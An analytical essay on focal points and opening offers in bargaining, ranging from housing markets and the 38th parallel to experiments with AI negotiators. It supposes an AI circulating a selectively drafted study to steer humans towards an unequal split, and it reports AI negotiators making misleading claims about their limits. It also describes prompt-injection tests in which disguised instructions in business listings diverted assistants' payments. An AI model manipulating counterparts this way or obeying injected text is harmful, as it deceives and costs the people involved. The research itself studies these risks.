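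Yielding can be better than having no deal, but a recipient can usually make a counteroffer instead. Suppose the AI offers the humans 20 units, and they can accept or ask for 35. Asking carries a 10 per cent chance that the talks collapse and leave them with 10. Otherwise, they can still take the 20 if the AI refuses. Asking is then worth the risk if the AI would agree more than about 7 per cent of the time when the talks continue. If conflict were certain unless the AI agreed, that chance would have to be above 40 per cent. So yielding at once is reasonable when something prevents a reply or makes it dangerous, as in Schelling's letter game, but much less reasonable in an ordinary conversation.

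It is also doubtful that people yield for this reason. An opening number can serve as a meeting place only if it lies inside the bargaining range. But Oesch and Galinsky cite a 2002 experiment by Oesch and Whyte in which the most effective openings were outside the range, though not so far outside that recipients dismissed them. A seller who opens above the buyer's limit can't expect her to agree to that number, so if she moves towards it, coordination on it can't be the reason.

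An opening outside the range could still create a focal point at another number. If both sides expect to split the difference between their first offers, every $1,000 that the owner adds to his opening raises the expected price by $500, even if the buyer knows what the owner is doing. Schweinsberg and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the first-offer conundrum*, used records of 26 million eBay negotiations to study how buyers weigh a lower price against the risk of no sale. Leuphana University Lüneburg's *Study on successful negotiation on the Internet published* (2023) reports that the two sides in these negotiations do not usually meet in the middle of their opening bids, which counts against splitting the difference as a general rule.

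One small experiment suggests that expectations still matter. Fassina and Whyte (2014), whose results Petrowsky and colleagues include, studied what happens when recipients flinch, or react to the opening number with visible shock. Without the flinch, openers had no advantage (0.03), and with it they did much worse than recipients (−0.95). The flinch changes what the opener thinks the recipient will accept, which is the belief that matters for coordination, without changing what the recipient believes the goods are worth. But the opener may also have taken the reaction as honest information about the recipient's limit, so this experiment doesn't prove the essay's case.

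A more direct test would compare how often pairs agree with and without an opening number. In the existing studies somebody always goes first, so the finding that ambitious openings cause more failures than moderate ones doesn't show whether having an opening number affects how often pairs agree. An experimenter could tell everyone both reservation prices, then have half of the pairs reveal their first proposals at the same time. If the essay is right, these pairs should agree less often than pairs in which one person opens with a number between the two reservation prices.

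### A recipient who knows that the number is strategic

Recipients can guard against misleading information by asking what the sender would have said anyway. If every owner of a $6,000 car asks for $9,000, the buyer learns nothing about a particular owner from his request and should ignore it when she estimates his reservation price.

General suspicion seems to offer less protection against a biased estimate. Anyone who negotiates over a price knows that the other side wants a favourable one, but the participants in these experiments still moved towards the opening number. The remedies that worked gave people something more specific to think about. In the 100-unit example, the humans could remind themselves that the AI gets only 40 from conflict, so it would gain from any deal that leaves them less than 60. A proposal of 20 would then no longer look close to the most they could get.

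But a better estimate doesn't change what the AI expects. If it will hold out at 20 because it expects the humans to give in, they still need a rival number that it will recognise, such as 50. They should state that number before discussion of the AI's proposal has gone far.

Ames and Mason's *Tandem anchoring* describes five studies of offers that name a range, such as "$7,200 to $7,600 for my car". They argue that the range affects both the recipient's guess at the seller's lowest price and how polite a tough counteroffer would seem. A buyer who has correctly guessed that the seller would take $6,500 may still hesitate to offer that little after an opening that sounds so reasonable.

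Suspicion can also weaken the focal point itself if the sender knows about it. An AI that thinks the humans will dismiss its opening offer as a tactic has less reason to expect them to settle at 20, and so less reason to hold out for it. Distrust that the humans hide behind a polite reply does not change what the AI expects, so they would do better to say openly that they will not treat 20 as a starting point.

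## Evidence from markets, treaties and borders

Records of real sales and treaties cover negotiations with larger stakes than laboratory games, and most of the negotiators were simply trying to get a good deal. But nobody assigned the focal points in these negotiations at random, so an outcome that stood out may also have been the one the stronger side could have obtained anyway.

### Round numbers in house prices

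Pope, Pope and Sydnor (2015), in *Focal points and bargaining in housing markets*, found that prices in a large set of American house sales spike sharply at round numbers, especially multiples of $50,000. If buyers and sellers only wanted to avoid awkward figures, rounding to the nearest thousand would have been enough. Pope and colleagues concluded that neither convenience nor the list price easily explains the pattern. *Do Rounding-Off Heuristics Matter?* (2023), using confidential records of individual offers, also suggests that the round numbers do not come from the list price, because sellers tend to ask for figures such as $349,999, while buyers' offers and final prices cluster at round numbers.

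A round number can also carry information. Backus, Blake and Tadelis (2015), in *Cheap Talk, Round Numbers, and the Economics of Negotiation*, argue that impatient sellers use round asking prices to signal that they will accept less for a quick sale. On an online marketplace, items listed at multiples of $100 received offers 5 to 8 per cent lower than items listed at neighbouring prices, but the offers arrived 6 to 11 days sooner and the items were 3 to 5 per cent more likely to sell. Such signalling explains why some sellers choose a round asking price, but not why a seller who asked for $349,999 would also settle on a round figure.

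Round numbers are natural focal points, but a bargainer may be able to influence which one the two sides move toward. Suppose a seller would accept $290,000 and a buyer would pay $360,000. Both $300,000 and $350,000 are in the bargaining range, so the seller gets $50,000 more if the early offers make $350,000, rather than $300,000, look like the natural place to end. The spikes in sales at round prices do not show who usually gains in this way, because some of the sales at $350,000 might otherwise have closed a little higher and others a little lower.

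### Meeting halfway

Bargainers create another kind of focal point whenever they exchange offers. If a seller asks for $200 and a buyer offers $160, $180 splits the difference. Keniston, Larsen and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness in Incomplete Information Bargaining*, looked for offers that split the difference in seven sets of records. For each new offer, they measured what share of the gap between the last two offers the bargainer conceded, which let them compare rickshaw fares with trade tariffs.

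| Setting | Negotiations | Offers that split the difference | Increase in chance of acceptance (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used cars, sold to dealers | 21,734 | 18% | 12.0 |
| Injury insurance claims | 74,356 | 4% | 21.9 |
| Spanish television game show | 204 | 14% | 15.1 |
| Rickshaw rides in Jaipur, India | 2,058 | 19% | 5.7 |
| Houses in Colorado | 176 | 8% | 15.8 |
| Trade tariffs, 1950–51 | 44,048 | 17% | 6.8 |
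| eBay | 6,976,776 | 12% | 8.5 |

The last column compares halfway offers with other offers after adjusting for the size of the concession. The estimates for rickshaws and houses are too imprecise to rule out no effect. Overall, people were more likely to accept a halfway offer than one that was slightly better for them. A wish to avoid arithmetic might explain why people propose the midpoint, but not why the other side would prefer it to more money. *Splitting the Difference in Incomplete-Information Bargaining* (Keniston, Larsen and colleagues, 2024) also reports that a halfway offer is less likely to make the other side leave.

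People who offer to split the difference may be easier to deal with in other ways, which could explain part of the effect. But some of the rickshaw passengers followed a script that fixed their counteroffers in advance, and halfway offers still did better on average in those negotiations. The driver's offers, however, partly determined which scripted numbers fell at the midpoint.

The midpoint stands out, but most offers fall elsewhere. In six of the seven settings, the average offer conceded less than half of the gap. Backus, Blake and colleagues studied more than 25 million eBay listings in *Sequential Bargaining in the Field* (2020) and found that stronger bargainers typically got better outcomes, even though many offers split the difference.

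Splitting the difference between two offers doesn't necessarily divide the gains from trade equally. Suppose a seller asks for $100 and the buyer refuses and offers $50. The buyer can claim that the item is worth no more than $100 to him, since he might otherwise have accepted. If the seller refuses $50, she can likewise claim that she needs at least that much. Keniston and colleagues suggest that both then treat the gap from $50 to $100 as the amount to divide, which makes $75 look fair. But the buyer might really value the item at $300, and the seller at nothing.

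Keniston and colleagues also proved that rational players can keep splitting the difference in equilibrium, but theory doesn't single out this equilibrium. A small change to their model would support 60–40 splits instead, so it takes a shared convention to explain why people favour the midpoint.

### What an extreme opening is worth

A seller who expects the buyer to split the difference gains 50 cents from every extra dollar she asks for. Suppose the buyer has offered $160 and the seller can always go back and accept that price. If she asks for $200, the midpoint is $180, and if she asks for $240, it is $200.

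The gain has a limit because the buyer may refuse to split a gap that looks absurd. Suppose he agrees to split the difference 75 per cent of the time when the seller asks for $200, 50 per cent when she asks for $240 and 25 per cent when she asks for $280. Her expected gains over $160 are then:

- at $200, 0.75 × $20 = $15;
- at $240, 0.50 × $40 = $20;
- at $280, 0.25 × $60 = $15.

She does best by asking for $240. A more skilful bargainer would have a better idea of where the buyer's patience runs out.

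The records suggest that such a limit exists. In all six settings where Keniston and colleagues could check, bargainers were less likely to split the difference when the first two offers were very far apart. Injury claimants often open with demands far above the eventual settlement, and insurers seldom respond by offering half.

An extreme offer also loses its influence if the bargainer who made it quickly retreats. After offers of $100, $50, $90 and $70, the midpoint of the last two offers is $80, while that of the first two is $75. In the used-car data, 18 per cent of offers split the last two offers and only 5 per cent split an earlier pair. The seller who asks for $240 therefore has to hold that price until the buyer proposes to split the difference, since each dollar she concedes before then lowers the midpoint by 50 cents.

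Sometimes the starting point exists before anybody makes an offer. In the tariff negotiations, many requests fell halfway between the existing tariff and zero. A country that expects such a request would do better to arrive with a tariff of 40 per cent than 20 per cent.

In the example of 100 units, suppose the humans propose 50 for themselves. If the AI offers them 20, the midpoint is 35, and if it offers them only 10, the midpoint falls to 30. The humans can bring it back to 35 by opening at 60 instead, but only if they know in time that the AI is likely to open so low.

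### The 1 per cent rule

In Schelling's example of contributions to the United Nations Relief and Rehabilitation Administration (UNRRA), one powerful party proposed the formula. Representatives of 44 governments met in Atlantic City in November 1943 to decide, among other things, who would pay for relief. The United States submitted a plan under which each contributing country would give 1 per cent of one year's national income. The Greymouth Evening Star's *Relief Assessment* (1943) put the American share at roughly $1.5 billion, more than half of what delegates expected to raise.

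Poorer countries objected. They wanted richer countries to pay a higher rate, according to Smithies (1946), *National Income as a Determinant of International Policy*, an economist's account written soon after the conference. One suggestion was to sort countries into broad groups by their ability to pay. After much discussion, the delegates kept the 1 per cent rule and allowed relief in special cases.

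The objectors had a principle, but it did not give them an obvious rate. A richer country might pay 1.2, 1.5 or 2 per cent, and Smithies thought economists could not say which rate would equalise the sacrifice. Without that knowledge, he argued, equal rates would cause the least resentment, because a country that paid a higher rate would feel cheated. But he also suggested exempting the income each country needed for its own minimum living standard, which would have lowered the bill for very poor countries. Schelling made a similar point about the tax game, in which proportional shares were the only alternative to an equal split that people could settle on without talking.

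American power is a simpler explanation. Each country's legislature would decide its contribution, so the conference could not have made Congress pay more. Yet the United States did not win every dispute. Time's *Drama in Atlantic City* describes how the smaller nations, each with a vote equal to America's, defeated a proposal by the United States and Britain to give Germany free relief if it could not pay. In that dispute, the opponents had a clear alternative, that Germany should pay. This difference fits Schelling's theory, but the disputes also differed in that refusing Germany free relief did not require the United States to contribute more.

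The final rule was also less simple than Schelling's phrase "a straight 1 per cent" suggests. Countries that the enemy had invaded did not have to contribute the 1 per cent, and others could give less if they could not afford it.

### A rule for the European market

Geoffrey Garrett and Barry Weingast's *Ideas, Interests, and Institutions* (1993) makes the best-known argument that a focal point in European politics was constructed. It examines how the members of the European Community agreed on a way to open their markets in the 1980s. The members had already abolished tariffs on one another's goods, but different national product standards still obstructed trade. They could negotiate common standards for each product, or let goods that met one country's rules be sold in all of them, an approach known as mutual recognition. Several arrangements would have left everyone better off.

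A dispute about a French blackcurrant liqueur brought the principle of mutual recognition to prominence. Germany had barred the drink because it contained less alcohol than German rules required. In the *Cassis de Dijon* case of 1979, the European Court of Justice ruled against Germany and said that a product lawfully sold in one member state should normally have access to the others. The European Commission, the Community's executive, then presented this as a general principle for the whole market. Garrett and Weingast argued that the ruling gave governments a shared idea of cooperation on which their expectations could converge.

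Critics give more weight to the governments' interests. On this view, the Single European Act of 1986, the treaty that launched the market programme, rested on bargains between Britain, France and Germany. After 1983, French economic policy had moved closer to British and German policy. France and Germany could also threaten to go ahead without Britain, so Britain had more to lose by holding out.

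Converging policies and the threat of exclusion help to explain why governments wanted a deal and why Britain accepted one, but they explain less well why the deal relied so heavily on mutual recognition. Mutual recognition may still have appealed to the larger states on its merits. To show that it worked as a focal point, a historian would need evidence that governments accepted it because they expected the others to settle on it.

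The Court and the Commission both helped create the focal point in this case. The Court resembled the mediator in Schelling's lost-money game, since it was not bargaining over the treaty. The Commission had a stake because it wanted a more integrated market, and it chose to describe a judgment about one drink as a rule for all goods. Garrett and Weingast expected ideas to matter most when the parties are similar in power and the possible agreements differ little in who benefits. The case is therefore weak evidence about a bargainer that is much stronger than the others and wants an unequal division.

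### The 38th parallel

In August 1945, as Japan prepared to surrender, American officials had to decide which army would disarm the Japanese troops in each part of Korea. The State Department wanted American forces to go as far north as they could. But according to National Geographic, the nearest American troops were 600 miles away on Okinawa, while Soviet forces were already entering Korea from the north.

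John McCloy, an official in the War Department, asked two colonels, Dean Rusk and Charles Bonesteel, to find a workable line through Korea. The diplomatic history organisation ADST recounts that they used a *National Geographic* map and consulted no experts on Korea. In a 1950 letter printed with the U.S. State Department's *Draft Memorandum to the Joint Chiefs of Staff*, Rusk explained that they chose the 38th parallel because they wanted the capital, Seoul, in the American zone. They knew that American troops could not reach the parallel first if the Soviet Union objected.

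The Soviet Union accepted the line, which surprised Rusk, who had thought it might insist on one further south. *Thirty-Eighth Parallel*, an encyclopedia entry, reports that the Soviets had 1.6 million troops on the borders of Manchuria and Korea, and that American officials gambled on Stalin's consent. In his reply to the American surrender plan, Stalin asked for part of the Japanese island of Hokkaido but for no change in Korea. He may have hoped that giving way in Korea would help him get a share of Japan. Both governments also regarded the division as temporary, according to Park's (1981) history of American policy in Korea, and this made it easier to accept.

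The parallel had some of the advantages of the letter R in Schelling's game. It was the only line anyone had proposed, time was short, and both sides could find it on any map. Russia and Japan had also discussed dividing Korea along it about forty years earlier. Rusk and Bonesteel did not know this when they chose the line, but if Soviet officials remembered it, the line may have looked less arbitrary to them.

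The colonels' choice of the parallel may also have been less improvised than Rusk's story suggests. General John Hull, a senior army planner, recalled that American officers had already considered it in late July, during the Potsdam Conference. Rusk also gave two dates for the colonels' meeting. In his 1950 letter, written from memory, he put it on the night of 10 August, but in his later memoir he put it on 14 August.

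The line held for less than five years, until North Korea invaded the South across it in June 1950. United Nations forces crossed it northward that autumn, and by the middle of 1951 the front had settled close to it again. The Chinese and North Korean negotiators then proposed restoring the parallel, but the United Nations side insisted on the actual front, which gave it more defensible ground. The armistice of 1953 followed the front, which crosses the parallel at an angle. By then, the armies' positions mattered more than the line the United States had proposed in 1945.

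### Hindsight and power

Schelling considered the 38th parallel a powerful focus for a stalemate in Korea. He thought the main alternative was the country's narrow "waist" further north, which was also conspicuous and was easier to defend. If the war had ended there, geography would have seemed to explain the result just as well. Most borders lie near some river, ridge, old boundary or line of latitude, so anyone who starts from the outcome can usually find a feature that seems to explain it. Market studies are less vulnerable to this because researchers can define a round number or a midpoint without knowing the final price of a sale.

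The historical cases also make it hard to separate salience from power, because the winning proposal had strong backers each time. The United States supplied most of UNRRA's money, France and Germany could threaten to leave Britain behind, and in August 1945 the United States had just used two atomic bombs and was about to occupy Japan. A better test would be a case where a weak party's conspicuous proposal defeated a strong party's less conspicuous one. Korea in 1945 comes closest to separating salience from power, because the balance of troops on the peninsula favored a line further south. But Stalin was bargaining over much more than the peninsula, so local strength is a poor measure of what he could have obtained.

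### Small seizures around red lines

A government that announces a red line tries to create a stopping place by warning that it will respond if anyone crosses the line. Even when both sides know exactly where the line is, a challenger may still commit a small violation if it expects no serious response.

The political scientist Dan Altman studies how states take territory by fait accompli, a limited seizure that leaves the victim to accept the loss or escalate. The U.S. Army War College's *Defining and Deterring Faits Accomplis* contrasts this with massing troops until the other side hands over the land. According to The National Interest's *Wanna Conquer Some Territory?* (2018), Altman counted 112 such land grabs between 1918 and 2016 and found them far more common than gains by coercion. According to the Dickey Center's *Dan Altman* (2026), states before 1945 often started a war and then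 tried to occupy large territories, whereas more recent challengers tend to seize a small area and then try to avoid a war.

The costs of war explain why this can work. In Fearon's example of two states dividing $100, fighting costs each state $20. Going to war over $2 worth of land would cost a state ten times what the land is worth, so fighting makes sense only if the state expects that loss to lead to others. The challenger therefore wants each seizure to look like its last.

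A challenger can also look for something the red line does not cover. A promise to defend a country's mainland may leave out an uninhabited island, and a warning against invasion may not settle what happens if soldiers arrive without uniforms. In 1948 the Soviet Union blocked the land routes to West Berlin without attacking the Western garrisons there. The Western powers flew supplies over the blockade instead of trying to break through it. Each side avoided the act that would have forced the other to choose between fighting and backing down.

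Clearer announcements close only some of these gaps. In slides on Altman's research, NSI (2018) calls a clear declaration "no panacea" and recommends tripwires in many cases. A tripwire is a small force placed where a challenger cannot take the territory without attacking the troops, as Western forces were in West Berlin. An attack on soldiers is more likely to draw a response than a minor land grab alone. But the other side may regard the deployment as a provocation.

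War on the Rocks points out that most of the seizures Altman studied involved small islands, rugged and thinly populated land, or covert infiltration. These cases are weak evidence that a challenger could take a capital city or a major port in the same way. The 112 cases show that small seizures happen often enough to matter, but we can't use them alone to calculate how often red lines fail, because they leave out the lines that deterred challengers.

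## Experiments with AI negotiators

Researchers who study AI negotiators can repeat one bargain many times, with a better model on one side or a different opening price, and compare the results. Historical cases don't allow this, since nobody can rerun the division of Korea with a weaker country proposing the line. To manufacture a focal point, an AI would have to predict what its counterpart finds obvious, make a division that favours itself stand out to both sides, and get the counterpart to settle on it. Researchers have tested parts of this process separately. In most of these experiments, AI systems bargained with each other, and developers have since released stronger models than any the researchers used.

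### What models and people find obvious

*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 20 language models on the questions that about 50 people in Amsterdam and Nottingham had answered in an earlier study. One question listed Friday lunchtime, Monday morning, Saturday night, Sunday night and Wednesday evening. Players had to pick an option for themselves, guess what a partner would pick, or try to match a partner. The main analysis used seven openly available models: versions of Llama 3 and Qwen 2 from 2024, and two sizes of OpenAI's GPT-oss from 2025.

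The score for each question is the chance that two randomly chosen players give the same answer, multiplied by the number of options. Random answers score about 1, and a five-option question scores 5 if everyone gives the same answer. Aharon and colleagues conclude that the models kept up with people on the Amsterdam questions but did clearly worse on the Nottingham ones. The averages for each model family are less clear-cut. When players tried to match on the Nottingham questions, people scored 2.18, the Llama models 2.50 and the Qwen models 2.14.

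Two models that match each other may still fail to match a person, and the standard instructions told each model that its partner was another model. When the options were Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario, people who were trying to match strongly favoured Florida, while models tended to choose whichever option came first. Given the years 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000, people guessing a partner's choice mostly said 2000, but models frequently chose 1979 because it is the only prime number. Across the Nottingham questions, the larger GPT-oss model favoured central options, meaning those around which the others are arranged symmetrically, whereas people used a wider range of cues. If an AI based its proposal on a prime number, people would probably not see that proposal as the obvious one.

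Aharon and colleagues also pooled people's answers with those of the larger GPT-oss model. On the Nottingham matching task, the mixed group scored about 1.31, which was 0.87 lower than people alone. If half of the answers came from the model, a quarter of the pairs were two people, who scored about 2.18, and a quarter were two copies of the model, which scored at least 1. The other half, which paired a person with the model, could then have averaged only about 1, no better than random choice.

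Changing the instructions narrowed this gap. When the prompt placed the model in Nottingham with a human partner from the same city, it chose Saturday night almost every time, and the mixed group's shortfall across all the Nottingham questions shrank from 0.87 to 0.49. Because the prompt changed both the partner and the place, part of the gain may come from just mentioning a human partner. Longer reasoning did not reliably help. Even with the Nottingham prompt, GPT-oss on its highest reasoning setting often chose 1978, the year Nottingham Forest won the football league.

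A model that can predict what a particular group of people will find obvious could use those predictions to choose its cues. In the 100-unit example, the AI might draft several versions of the background study, predict which division each would bring to mind, and circulate the one that pointed most clearly to 20 for the humans. Aharon and colleagues did not test this. They wrote the options, and the model only had to choose among them. They warn that people could use the same prompting method to manipulate choices.

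The study also included a game in which the players' interests partly conflicted. It was a version of the bargaining table, where closeness had helped people coordinate as long as the discs did not differ too much in value. Each player assigned every disc to one side or the other. If the two players agreed, that side received the disc's value, and if they disagreed, both lost a fifth of it. Aharon and colleagues scored GPT-oss against choices university students had made in an earlier experiment.

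| First player | First player's total | Students' total as second player |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 23.8 | 27.6 |
| GPT-oss | 29.1 | 31.7 |
| A rule that gives each disc to the closer side | 31.7 | 33.9 |
| A rule that claims every disc | 37.5 | −11.1 |

The model divided the discs by closeness more reliably than the students did, and both sides gained. It would have earned more by claiming everything, but only because the students' choices were recorded in advance and they could not retaliate. GPT-oss did not exploit this even when prompted to maximise its own payoff, and the larger version earned slightly less with that instruction than without it. The model was good at using a focal point already on the board, but it had no opportunity to move the discs.

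### Opening prices between AI systems

An opening number influences AI negotiators much as it does people. The clearest evidence comes from an experiment on old models, because the researchers set the opening number themselves. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (Oh, Aghazada and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment, in which Google models from 2023 and 2024 bought a camera from an AI seller. The table shows the average price they paid.

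| Buyer | Seller opens at $550 | Seller opens at $520 | Buyer opens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $444.60 | $432.10 | $422.60 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | $470.20 | $455.40 | $434.70 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | $481.40 | $476.00 | $485.60 |

Lowering the seller's first price by $30 saved the three buyers about $12, $15 and $5. If a buyer's offer stayed the same and the two sides always split the difference, the buyer would save $15. Opening first helped two of the buyers and seems to have hurt the third.

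Newer models show a similar pattern, though the evidence is weaker. In *The Illusion of Rationality*, Ríos, Manrique and colleagues (2025) ran 100 sales in which copies of the same model played seller and buyer. The rank correlation between the opening price and the final price, where 1 would mean that they always rose together, was 0.78 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.91 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, both from 2025. However, the researchers first expressed both prices as fractions of the gap between the seller's cost and the buyer's limit, which could produce a correlation even if the opening price had no influence on the final one. For example, if every sale opened at 50 and closed at 45, the fractions would be 0.75 and 0.63 with a cost of 20 and a limit of 60, but 0.25 and 0.13 with a cost of 40 and a limit of 80.

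The AI sellers' costs varied from 20 to 40, yet their opening prices clustered on multiples of five, especially 50. Ríos and colleagues point out that this clustering makes the models predictable and perhaps exploitable, for instance by a bargainer who plans where the midpoint will fall.

In one set of experiments, AI negotiators did worse when only they knew the other side's limit, though that knowledge should also be an advantage. Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026), in *Used Car Salesbots?*, tested five models from late 2025 and 2026, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. An AI buyer and an AI seller named prices at the same time for up to six rounds, and a deal closed at the midpoint once the buyer's price was at least as high as the seller's. When both knew both limits, they split the gains from trade almost equally, with the buyer getting between 50 and 56 per cent. When only one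 side knew both limits, the uninformed side got the larger share, between 58 and 70 per cent when it was the buyer and between 62 and 68 per cent when it was the seller.

Miceli-Barone and colleagues explain that the informed side made concessions towards an extreme number proposed by a counterpart that did not know how extreme it was. Schelling's parachutist with a broken receiver benefited from similar ignorance. The informed models also made misleading claims about their own limits, but gained little from them. An AI that behaved like this in the 100-unit example might concede to humans who confidently asked for 50, even though it knew how badly they would do in a conflict.

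### What training for profit teaches

Most of these models had no training in bargaining, and such training changes how they open negotiations. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a Qwen3 model from 2025 to buy household goods from an AI seller. The model's reward was the share it kept of the gap between its budget and the seller's cost. It received no reward if the talks failed, and a penalty if it offered more than its budget.

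Before training, the model opened by offering almost its whole budget. Within 12 training steps it learned to open far lower, although nobody had told it to anchor. Over the next eight steps its offers became so low that many talks ended in deadlock. It later recovered by learning to support low offers with persuasive arguments, and eventually kept more of the gains than models over ten times its size. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) reports a similar change in a small model, with the average opening offer falling from 96 to 36 per cent of the buyer's limit. Before training, 62 per cent of the buyer's opening messages revealed that limit or stated a budget.

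So the incentive to earn more is enough to produce extreme openings, but these fall short of manufacturing a focal point. The buyer only had to learn that low first offers raised its reward, and it could do that without predicting what the seller would find obvious or expect it to accept.

Miceli-Barone and colleagues found that trained bargainers can also push an untrained counterpart outside the bargaining range. They trained a small 2025 Qwen3 model to sell, and in one version the average price was above the buyer's limit, so the buyer lost money by agreeing. The range protects only a party that refuses bad deals, and an AI that negotiates for people may be too eager to agree. When both sides had the same training, prices moved in the seller's favour instead of settling at the midpoint, and more talks failed, which destroyed up to 14 per cent of the available gains.

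The trained models' messages stayed bland while their offers became more extreme. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of AI buyers and sellers in supply chains, likewise suggests that numbers can matter more than words. Removing the messages and leaving only the offers hardly changed the buyers' average share, and models from different companies kept their characteristic ways of dividing the gains. Four models shifted towards one side or the other, while five, including GPT-5.2 from 2025, showed no detectable change. The study contrasts this with earlier work on open-ended talks, in which a warm style affected the outcome. A bargainer who relies on describing the problem well may therefore gain little when the procedure allows only numbers.

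### Getting in first

In a market with several sellers, the first proposal can win because the buyer doesn't wait for another. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built a simulated market where customers' AI assistants buy meals or building work from businesses' AI agents. They report that responding first gives a business a 10- to 30-fold advantage.

This figure comes from counting how often the assistants chose the first, second and third proposals to reach them. The first won between 60 and 100 per cent of the time, and the third almost never did. The advantage is the ratio between these two rates, so a tenfold advantage doesn't mean that the fastest business charged 10 times as much or made 10 times the profit. If order made no difference, each proposal would win a third of the time, so even a proposal that always wins does only three times as well as it would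 if order didn't matter. The ratio varied. When GPT-4.1 (2025) chose among contractors, it took the first proposal 60 per cent of the time and the third 13.3 per cent, a ratio of 4.5. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o (2024) took the first every time in some tests.

Bansal and colleagues think the assistants settled for the first acceptable offer instead of comparing several. As in Schelling's letter game, a rival proposal is never considered. But an assistant that buys the first suitable meal doesn't need to predict what anyone else will do, so the result is better evidence for the value of controlling the order of options than for a focal point.

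Position on a list had much less effect. When choosing among three identical businesses, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash (2025) picked each position about equally often. Only a small Qwen3 model strongly favoured one position, the third. However, the assistants had no reason to match anyone else's choice in these games, and people follow labels mainly when they have such a reason.

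A longer list also led to worse choices. When a search returned 100 businesses instead of three, the benefit to customers fell by about 4 per cent with GPT-4o, 44 per cent with GPT-5 (2025) on its minimal reasoning setting, and 65 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4 (2025). Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many the search returned. A party that controls the list might therefore weaken its counterpart by adding options, a tactic similar to the clutter in Schelling's tax game.

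Bansal and colleagues also tested descriptions in which a business lied. Some included fake awards, invented reviews or alarming rumours about competitors, while others contained text disguised as instructions to the assistant. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected, but GPT-4o and two smaller models were vulnerable, and the fake instructions often diverted all of their payments to the dishonest business. However, a background study that only leaves out equal gains contains no false claim for a wary assistant to detect.

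### A better model on one side

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested AI negotiators of unequal skill in a market for real goods. In December 2025, the AI company recruited 69 of its employees and gave each a budget of $100. An AI agent interviewed each employee about what they wanted to buy and sell, then negotiated for them without further instructions. Anthropic ran four copies of the market at once. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's most capable model at the time. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Opus or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The employees then carried out the 186 deals from one of the Opus-only markets, which were worth just over $4,000 in total.

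For the same item, an Opus seller obtained $2.68 more on average than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. These are substantial differences given a median price of $12. In one market, Opus asked for $60 for a lab-grown ruby, attracted several bidders and sold it for $65. In another, Haiku asked for $40 for the ruby and accepted $35. A broken folding bicycle sold for $65 with Opus as the seller's agent and $38 with Haiku, although the buyer and seller were the same people. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively did not reliably change prices once Anthropic accounted for the higher asking prices that aggressive sellers had requested.

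The ruby example suggests that a more ambitious opening helped, but the averages do not show how Opus gained its advantage. For example, it may have been better at finding keen buyers, which Anthropic acknowledges could exaggerate the price gaps.

One exchange about the bicycle, between two Opus agents, comes close to manufacturing a focal point. The seller's agent suggested $75. The buyer's agent, which had not yet made an offer, proposed to "meet in the middle at $55". That would have been the middle only if the buyer had already offered $35. The seller's agent then suggested splitting the difference at $65, which is halfway between $75 and $55, and the buyer's agent agreed. By calling its first offer a compromise, the buyer's agent made an ambitious number look like the result of a fair procedure, and the seller's agent did not challenge the description. This is a single anecdote, and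 the phrase may have been a habit of speech rather than a plan. The buyer's agent might also have reached $65 by offering $55 without mentioning a middle.

People did not seem to notice when they had the weaker agent. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated deals by Opus agents 4.05 on average and deals by Haiku agents 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 their results with Haiku, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

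These ratings matter because much of the resistance to unequal divisions in laboratory games came from players who could see how much more the other side would get. Project Deal's participants did not know the lowest price a seller would have accepted, so they could not make that comparison. A gap of two or three dollars between colleagues is also easy to overlook, so the result does not show that people would fail to notice losing 30 units out of 100.

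Other models show similar inequalities. In sales simulated by Ríos and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro was the only model that tended to earn more than its opponents as both buyer and seller, while GPT-4.1 mini (2025) consistently earned the least.

### AI against people

None of these results comes from a live negotiation between an AI and a person. *Personality engineering with AI agents* (2026), a review of the use of AI agents in negotiation research, reports mixed evidence on whether findings carry over from one setting to the other.

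*PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5 against students on negotiation courses at an American business school. In 68 negotiations over the price of a property, GPT-5 took 60.3 per cent of the gains. GPT-5 was always the buyer, so an advantage in that role may explain part of the difference. In 40 negotiations over a job offer with several terms, the students took 53.8 per cent, which is statistically indistinguishable from an equal split. They had just received coaching for this kind of task, so it is unclear whether the coaching helped them or whether negotiating over several terms suits people better than negotiating over a single price.

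The price result shows that a model from 2025 could already outbargain trained people when only one number was at stake. But Zhu and colleagues measured who got more, and a bargainer can get more by bluffing, judging the other side's limit well or being stubborn, so focal points may have had nothing to do with the result.

People may also treat an AI differently because they know what it is. Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026), in *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, had 2,234 people play a game in which at least two of three players had to agree on how to divide 12 points. The screen labelled each opponent as human or AI, although people made every decision. In groups with both labels, players labelled as AI earned about 18 per cent less. When human-labelled players faced one opponent of each kind, they first proposed giving 3.3 points to the "human" and 2.4 to the "AI".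 The gap persisted in deals that all three players accepted, and it was about as large when the instructions said the AI was acting for a person.

In the experiment by Godazgar and colleagues, "AI" was only a label, and it put the side that carried it at a disadvantage. An AI that bargains openly with people may therefore face a natural focal point that is worse for it than an equal split, which would give it more reason to speak first. The experiment cannot show how far a skilled AI would overcome this disadvantage, or whether people would also discount a description because an AI had written it.

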